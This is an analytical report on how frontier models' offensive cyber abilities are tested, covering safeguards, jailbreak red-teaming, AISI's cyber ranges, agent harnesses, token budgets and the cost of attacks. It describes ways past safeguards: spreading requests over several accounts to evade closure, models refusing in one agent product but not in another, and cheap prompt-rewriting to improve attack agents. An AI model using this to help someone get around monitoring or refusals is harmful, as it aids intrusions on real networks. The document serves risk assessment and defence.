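Account monitoring works against this by penalising failed attempts. If, again for illustration, a provider closed an account at the fifth refusal, someone whose requests each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of being answered would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one answer before the closure. The chance of getting ten would be about one in 70 million, because the closure removes the retries that made the long attack feasible. With ten accounts, however, the same person would have 50 tries and a 99 per cent chance of at least one answer. The rule's value therefore depends on whether the provider can recognise one person behind several accounts.

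OpenAI does not publish a fixed number of refusals that leads to account closure, and it says its thresholds vary between products. It gives its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users so they can catch abuse spread over several conversations. Businesses that build on its API can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Without these identifiers, a malicious user is harder to distinguish from the service's other users.

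If the classifiers missed one in ten of the answers that got past Astra's refusals, fewer than one trick prompt in a hundred would get past both. The one in ten is an invented figure, and the real proportion could be much higher. A prompt that gets past the refusals may also be the kind that gets past the classifiers, which would then add little protection. OpenAI tries to avoid such shared failures in its biology safeguards by training the refusals separately from the classifiers.

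### The same benchmark with and without safeguards

The most direct evidence would come from running one benchmark twice on the same model, with the production safeguards off and then on. One such comparison exists for an older model. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 no longer succeeded at any task once Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's filters. Their protected run used the standard prompt, so it shows what happens when a customer asks openly, but not when one tries to deceive the filter.

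OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra contains no such pair for ExploitBench or ExploitGym. The completion rates in the table above are the closest substitute, because they compare the same tasks under standard and Daybreak Blue access. By that measure, an ordinary customer who asks openly gets about one fortieth as many proof-of-concept exploits as a vetted one. But OpenAI designed those tasks to check whether safeguards interfere with useful defensive work, and we can learn little from them about someone trying to get around the safeguards.

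Part of OpenAI's red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, does address that case. The testers kept the safeguards on and used ExploitBench to judge whether jailbreaks were useful. This design is sensible because a jailbreak that gets the model to answer may also confuse it so much that the answer is worthless. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or systematic variations on established attacks led to a qualifying exploit. Astra scored 100 per cent without the safeguards, so this is strong evidence that the jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about in September 2026 no longer gave access to its full ability.

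In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development even with its safeguards on. The company then took measures against them.

One part of the automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which a customer sees. Four outside companies, which could see the stage at which the safeguards blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. An attacker would have less information than any of these testers. But many more people can try to jailbreak a public product, and they can keep trying for as long as it is on sale. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind.

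Testers could more easily get results with and without safeguards by taking both from the same runs. In one of its tests on Astra's behaviour, OpenAI ran the safeguards in "observation-only mode", in which they could monitor the model but not stop it. A tester who ran a cyber benchmark in that mode could count how many exploits the model completed and how many of those runs the classifiers would have interrupted. The figures would still not account for attackers who adapt after a block, but readers would at least see both a protected and an unprotected result.

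Testers still report results for newer models run without safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks.

### Vetted customers and blocked defenders

OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders has two tiers. Daybreak Blue lets approved people and organisations use OpenAI's general models for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. The stricter tier, Daybreak Red, offers the specially trained cyber models for exploit development and authorised attacks on a client's systems. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires them to attest that their work is legal, restricts what they may do and monitors them.

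A malicious customer could try to join under false pretences or take over a member's account. OpenAI includes stolen identities in its threat model, and from 1 September 2026 it required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that prevent anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. Members who do not turn on the stronger account protection get only standard access to Astra. These precautions do little against an approved employee who misuses their access, which is one reason the monitoring continues inside the programme.

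The access each tier gets also changes over time, so a statement about what "customers" can do with a model should specify the date and the tier. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August 2026, it recommended Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. With the first Astra, Daybreak Blue members were to get the advanced cyber functions only after the initial group of testers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI planned to limit reduced refusals to the smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red.

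OpenAI could further lower the risk from malicious customers by refusing more requests, but this would also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders already face high refusal rates across the leading models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model meant to help, completed only 57.3 per cent of OpenAI's advanced requests, and security researchers complained. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

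Hugging Face met this problem during a real attack. Its security team asked a leading commercial model to analyse the attack logs, but the model's guardrails blocked the request because they could not distinguish someone investigating an intrusion from someone carrying one out. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Daybreak Blue "fixes the gap" that had stopped Hugging Face's responders. It does so only for organisations that already have approval, so a company that discovers an intruder before it has applied is in the same position as Hugging Face was.

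Attackers can also switch to open-weight models. ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers label as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown's parent business sells protection against such threats, and a download count doesn't measure how capable a model is or what people do with it. But these models are products with no protected configuration, so a test with the safeguards off is a test of what the user gets.

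## Simulated networks and real ones

AISI tests models on simulated networks, and a model that takes over one of these may do much worse against a real company's network, even without safeguards. During 2026, AISI made its simulated networks harder to attack. Other researchers tested agents on real software and, in one case, on a university network in daily use.

### Routes that the testers planted

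In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI used in April 2026, a model's final task is to steal data from a protected internal database. To get there, it has to explore the network, exploit weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer compiled programs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused data from this simulation, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI explains that experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them in sequence. The sequence begins after the attacker has gained access to the network.

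At first, models advanced along this route gradually. In a paper on its ranges, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Within 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The models got further with larger token budgets, and the best single run completed 22 steps. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same token limit. Since three of the Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is more than half of the route.

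AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this result was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in sections made up of ordinary IT systems.

Both results were out of date within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the one Anthropic's partners received, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

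Neither range contained a defender, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI had already concluded in April that such targets would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber defence.

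### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped to review the security design. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers, and a forest is its largest self-contained unit. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run protective software.

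Nobody planted a route to the goal in Zero Energy, which affects how to read both success and failure. A model in The Last Ones can rely on every obstacle having a solution. Nobody knew of a solution to Zero Energy until two models found one. Before that, another model's failures weren't evidence about that model, because the goal might have been impossible to reach.

The models started on an attacker's computer connected to the network, with no login details for it. AISI told them the objective but gave no hints. They had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the research domain's built-in administrator account. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this hash as a reusable credential. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and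 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 at the median. Both models succeeded every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra only in speed and cost.

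AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the range "took five months to design, build, and secure" and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The forecasters knew the network's defences in detail, so their error suggests that expert judgement about what will keep a new model out deserves less trust than it usually gets.

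AISI was also struck by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Part of the difference may come from the change of test, because a model has less reason to do original research on a range with a planted route. Sol's failures on the same range are better evidence that the Astra models are more capable.

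### How much the caveats matter

AISI's most damaging caveat is that an error in the range's router settings let the models reach protected internal services and domain controllers (the machines that manage accounts and logins) without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise".

Because of this error, the result is not evidence that Astra can break into a hardened company from the outside. The error also weakens the claim about an intruder who is already inside. Someone who has taken over an employee's laptop cannot necessarily reach the domain controllers, because well-run networks isolate them, and the error let the models skip some of that isolation. The task was still not easy, because the models had no login details. If Sol had the same head start, its failures show that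 the head start was not enough to succeed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test separately from outside and inside the network.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections called virtualisation-based security, because they worked badly on simulated machines running inside other simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in an isolated part of the computer. The models' goal was a login secret, so turning it off could have made part of the task easier. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The missing updates make the range less like a very well-run network but not necessarily less like an ordinary one, since real organisations also fall behind with updates.

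Other differences could make real networks harder or easier to attack than the simulated one. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, whereas most organisations rely on cloud providers to manage accounts and security. A model that can defeat an office network of Windows machines may not be able to attack those services. The model also only had to recover an administrator's credential, while a criminal would still have to find something worth stealing and get it out. On the other hand, the range had no real users to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in real companies, both of which give attackers opportunities.

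AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, blocked internet access and monitored the runs separately. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI, which had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version. The company said the model it put on sale had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, and that wider access required an additional security review.

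AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better agent software, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. That is reasonable for how well the models could do on this range, but 12 out of 12 is not a floor for success against real companies, because a security team, the Windows protections missing from the range and proper isolation would all lower the rate.

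### Some networks, though not any network

The NCSC responded with a post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that they don't show a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

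These statements are consistent because they need very different evidence. Showing that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation would require testing many such organisations with their security teams at work, which a single simulated network without a security team cannot replace. The claim that AI would compromise some networks is plausible as long as many are weaker than the one the models defeated, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

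This argument is sensible but not conclusive, because real networks differ in kind as well as in strength. A model that can defeat one network can't necessarily defeat every weaker one. For example, a carelessly run firm that keeps its accounts with a large cloud provider may be weak in most respects and still withstand the particular methods that worked on Zero Energy. The evidence therefore supports "perhaps likely", but probably nothing stronger.

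In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an article on the centre's annual report, quotes security managers who still see default passwords, exposed systems and badly protected remote access. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote service. These are all ways of getting in, whereas AISI's three ranges in effect measured what happens afterwards, so they leave out the stage at which many attacks presumably fail.

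Even a small share of vulnerable networks would be worrying, because many criminals don't care who their victims are. If, for illustration, a model could take over one network in 20 and each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, an attacker would pay about $3,360 per success. The true figure could be far higher, since real networks are larger, failed attempts may run longer and the attacker must first get into each network. But cost alone wouldn't deter attackers unless it were very much higher.

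An attacker would also need a model that is willing to help. Haigh expects one to become available because, according to AISI, open-weight models lag behind the leading ones by four to six months, which would put abilities like Astra's into open models during 2027. AISI was more cautious in an earlier comparison. It found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would also reproduce the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Haigh is right, disabled safeguards will no longer be a reason to discount evaluation results when considering attackers with enough computing power to run such a model.

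The difference between a simulated attack and a real one remained important for the products on sale in December 2026. AISI listed the obstacles between its result and a real attack: the model's safeguards and monitoring, and the need to gain initial access and avoid or outpace a team of defenders.

### Real software with no planted flaw

Tests on commercial software are less artificial than tests on a purpose-built network, because nobody designed the software's flaws as an exercise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests the company ran with OpenAI. In its FrontierCyber suite, a model receives current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that the testers can verify. Some tasks require finding a new flaw, while others involve a known one in a realistic setting. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench,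 a set of long attack scenarios, and a set of narrower "atomic" challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
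| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Irregular sorts tasks by predicted difficulty, which is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was also a poor guide. So a model that fails at one level won't necessarily fail at the next.

Some of the successes were against widely used software. Astra found an unknown flaw in the latest release of a common open-source database and developed it into an attack that runs commands on the server. It also found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app with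 read-only access to text messages to change or delete them.

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict the Critical rating, since both of OpenAI's conditions for that level refer to hardened systems or targets. But CursDeGuvernare reports that the models' behaviour in Zero Energy supported OpenAI's judgement that both had reached Critical.

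Much of the disagreement is about what "hardened" means. OpenAI's threshold uses that word, Irregular writes "fully hardened" without listing the targets it means, and AISI called a network hardened although it lacked Credential Guard. OpenAI's own experts got Astra through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but they may have chosen different targets from Irregular's or worked harder at them. Irregular's negative finding carries some weight because it goes against the assessment of a client that Irregular worked with and thanked for its commitment to testing, though more effort might have produced an attack. Published evidence has established well that Astra can find new flaws in widely used products, but the claim that it can defeat the best-protected ones depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

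### A university network with 8,000 machines

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a live network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The researchers, most of them from Stanford University, had permission to test the computer science networks of a large research university, which comprised about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. They also paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. The agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, and the comparison counted only the agents' first ten hours.

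Participants earned points for the seriousness of each flaw and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it. The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers had built, came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals. It submitted 11 flaws, nine of which were genuine. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false ones. The agents also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, a difficulty that seldom arises in command-line exercises.

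The professionals' results are as informative about real networks as the agents' results. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, ran firewalls on individual machines and had a strict update policy. Even so, each of the ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave system-level or administrator-level access, and together they found 49 different flaws. This supports the NCSC's view of live networks more directly than a simulation can. However, each participant received an account with a student's permissions, so this test also began partly inside the network. The scoring also rewarded finding individual flaws, which is much less than taking control of a whole network.

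The study also provides a rare check on whether exercise scores carry over to a real network. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in a simpler agent program called CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, the lowest score of any participant. ARTEMIS helped the model plan and keep track of its work over many hours, but gave it no extra knowledge of hacking. That help matters little in a short exercise on one machine but a great deal on a network of thousands.

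Tests by the security firm XBOW point to another difference between exercises and live systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview performed worse without access to the running system than without the source code. Many flaws arise from how people configure software, or from the interaction of parts that are each secure on their own. Exploit benchmarks, which supply a known flaw in a single program, barely test for these.

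The university study used only publicly available models, all much weaker than Astra. Their trained refusals were inconsistent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another agent program running on GPT-5 both refused the task, but the same underlying models did not refuse when ARTEMIS ran them. A refusal by one product therefore doesn't show that its model will refuse inside another, at least for models of that period. If the model doesn't refuse, safeguards outside it, such as classifiers and account monitoring, would have to stop the attack.

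### Tests with defenders

The university network was real, but its defence during the test was not entirely realistic. The IT staff knew about the study, and one of them watched the logs for problems. A member of the research team observed the agents throughout and could end a session. These were precautions against accidental damage, and they provide little evidence about whether an unsuspecting security team would have noticed the agents, or how quickly it would have removed them.

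AISI had announced in April that future ranges would include active monitoring, detection on individual machines and real-time response. Zero Energy had the automated protection, but no human or AI system responded to incidents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argued that useful tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledged that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Two laboratories could report very different scores for the same model just because one had hired a better security team.

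The consultancy Booz Allen has a partial solution. Its index measures how far a model gets through an attack on a live Active Directory network, using evidence from network traffic, computer logs and an intrusion-detection system instead of the model's own account. These records show what a defender could have noticed, but not whether one would have reacted in time.

Speed then becomes important. If a security team has a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing and removing the intruder, an attack that takes t hours and would have worked without defenders succeeds with probability 0.95ᵗ. At GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, that probability is about 11 per cent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours it is 45 per cent, and for the fastest run it is 76 per cent. Both models got a perfect score on AISI's undefended range, but with defenders present the newer one might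 succeed about four times as often.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the real one probably varies between attackers. A model that runs many experiments on a network may set off more alarms than a cautious human would, and trying to avoid detection would probably slow it down. The only direct measurement of evasion skill is not very alarming. Astra beat Sol in nearly everything Irregular tested, but they scored almost the same on the evasion tasks, at 52 and 51 per cent.

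Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this help. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how a joint centre of the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is examining the safe use of frontier models in cyber defence across the public sector. If defenders adopt such models quickly, results from undefended ranges will increasingly exaggerate the danger they face. Organisations without a security team will gain much less from this, and Zero Energy most resembles their networks in this respect.

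## Agent software, computing budgets and human help

The same model can score differently on a cyber range like Zero Energy depending on the agent software, the token budget, any human guidance and what testers tell it about the target. A test may give a model more of this help than a consumer product does, but less than a skilled attacker would.

### The loop around the model

The harness in an offensive test runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it on a test machine and adds the output to the next prompt, along with the record of earlier steps. The loop continues until the model submits the right answer or uses up its budget.

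Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long attempt also needs some form of memory. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers had each model summarise its earlier steps whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens and continue from the summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers. After a submission, the researchers prompted it to refine the answer or try something quite different. AISI's cyber tests used a very similar set-up, in which the model was told whether it had succeeded but not how close it was.

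In a chat application without tools, the user has to do most of this work by running each command, copying back the result and deciding whether to go on. A coding agent does these steps itself, but it may stop much sooner than a test harness. On the university network that Lin and colleagues used, OpenAI's Codex reported that it had finished in less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in just under two hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, hands work to other models with instructions written for each job, and passes their findings to a component that tries to reproduce them. ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears its memory and resumes.

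GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, though the samples were too small for statistical tests. Codex is a commercial product, whereas CyAgent comes from the research group behind the Cybench exercises. A harness designed for testing therefore does not necessarily draw out more of a model's abilities than one that customers already have. GPT-5 in Codex also outscored two of the ten professionals.

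The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A subscription to one company's chat application doesn't include all three, but anyone who pays each company for API access can combine them. ExploitGym's results also suggest that combining models might solve more tasks. The best single model solved 157 tasks in two hours, while all the models together, including some longer runs, solved 239.

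### How scores rise with the token budget

Before the models of late 2025, testers could keep computing budgets small without missing much, because models soon got stuck. AISI and Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

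AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

S(T) ≈ a + b log₂ T

S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens allowed, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points. A larger budget can raise a low score substantially, but each further gain of 5.4 points would take twice as many extra tokens as the one before, starting with 50 million and then 100 million.

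In a later paper, AISI tested whether the curve had flattened. It counted a curve as flat if, at its end, ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. The earlier checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's April test.

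Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a person one minute needed thousands of tokens, an hour's work needed millions, and a week's work would need billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

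The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. For the leading models, the estimate is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. AISI had used the smaller budget when it estimated that task length was doubling every 4.7 months.

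Extra time helps some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues raised ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. A consumer product that limits long sessions would therefore hold back the stronger model far more than the weaker one.

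### What a long attempt costs

A budget of 50 million tokens is smaller than it sounds, because AISI counts the model's input as well as its output, and a harness normally resends the record of earlier steps with each new one. Once that record reaches 100,000 tokens, 50 million tokens are enough for about 500 more steps.

At that limit, an attempt in AISI's study with Irregular cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the most expensive attempts used their whole token budget, 100 million tokens would cost up to $120 at the same rates. Newer models can cost more. The same number of tokens would cost about $230 at the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

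No one seems to have published a comparison of these budgets with the allowances in consumer subscriptions. Budgets of this size would hardly discourage organised criminals who pay by the token. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, cite an estimate that attackers take more than a billion dollars a year from victims through ransomware alone.

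The price of one attempt can still mislead, because most attempts at a hard task fail. Irregular proposes a better measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The last column of this table applies it to ExploitGym's 898 tasks, using the estimated average costs that Wang and colleagues published:

| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
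|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most to run but the least per working exploit. Opus 4.7 often gave up early and solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but each success cost a third as much. Seven successes are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who wants value for money may prefer a model that quickly abandons hopeless cases, even if it scores badly on a benchmark.

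The largest budget is usually not the best one for an attacker. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows and later rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A very large budget is right for testing what a model can do at all, but an attacker with many possible victims would probably stop sooner and move on to another.

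### Improving an agent for less than $36

Attackers can also change the agent itself. Wei and colleagues tested how much they could improve an agent with very little money and no help from experts or stronger models. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing harness for capture-the-flag tasks. On 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, a single attempt succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then used the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, and raised the success rate to above 81 per cent, a relative increase of more than 40 per cent.

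The simplest methods tested were allowing more attempts and more steps in each attempt. Others had the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, redesign its workflow, or train on its own successful attempts. Rewriting the prompt worked best for the money. Training on only 33 successes improved results on tasks the model had not seen, but it also made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

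Part of the 40 per cent comes from repeated attempts, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. That is a fair measure for an attacker who analyses a program on his own computer and can start afresh as often as he likes, but not for an attack on a live system that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Against such a system, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice targets, which takes more computing. The model and the exercises were also modest even for 2025, so the result is no reason to expect the same gain from Astra on a hardened network. But almost any attacker would be able to use these cheap methods, and many evaluations do not try them.

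An attacker with more money could retrain a model much more thoroughly. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, as capable as possible in dangerous fields. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They expected improvements in particular areas but no dramatic change overall, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same kind.

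Customers of a closed product such as Astra don't have the model's weights, so they can't retrain it this way. They can still rewrite prompts, build a better harness and repeat attempts. Wei and colleagues got their largest gain from a method that needs no access to the weights.

### Source code and other clues

A model's score depends partly on what testers tell it about the target. In ExploitGym, the model works on a known flaw and doesn't need to discover one. Testers can withhold the description of the flaw or the input that triggers it, but every task comes with the source code, so the results Wang and colleagues published don't show how much the source code contributes.

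Whether this help is unrealistic depends on the target. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so an attacker has the same advantage there. If the maintainers have already published a fix, the attacker can also study that, which ExploitGym withholds by default. For commercial software whose source code is secret, the test gives the model something most attackers would lack.

Other benchmarks give models different amounts of information. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications, without giving models the source code or a description of the flaw. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench provides the code of 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain, often to handle money) that attackers had already exploited. Models get one attempt on CVE-Bench and eight on SCONE-Bench, where Mythos Preview exploited every contract. The tasks differ too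 much for a comparison of the two scores to show the effect of seeing the code.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of clues more directly. They selected four flaws that human testers had found on the university network and ARTEMIS had missed, then had ARTEMIS, running on GPT-5, look for each one with five levels of hints and up to two hours per level. It found three of the flaws with the most detailed hints and the other with medium hints. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had mostly failed to recognise where a flaw might be, and could usually exploit one once it knew where to look. With only one attempt per level, the results are weak evidence of how detailed a hint has to be. But they suggest that an agent guided by an expert could do considerably more than an unassisted test would show.

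### What expert users add

Security companies with early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models, checked their findings and picked out the flaws that could be exploited, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30 per cent of the models' reports were false alarms, though the share fell as the company taught the models about the systems they were searching.

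XBOW called Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits" but found it weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. Albert Ziegler, the company's head of AI, described a model as "a brain without a body" that works best with a human whose skill matches its power. Cisco researchers found that telling models to be more careful helped less than making them state claims in a checkable form and then verify them. A well-designed harness can therefore do some of the checking that would otherwise need an expert.

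All these companies sell security products or expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion that customers still need experts. The need for expertise is also less of an obstacle to professional criminals. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that attackers will not face the same learning curve, because they already know how to exploit software. False alarms are probably less of a problem for them too, since they need only one flaw that works and can often test it on a private copy of the software, while defenders have to review every report.

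### Does AI make people better attackers?

The reports from security companies have no comparison group. The best controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people three chains of attack tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

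The measured benefit of AI access was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most at the beginning, which suggests that AI gave them some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue rather than skill at every stage.

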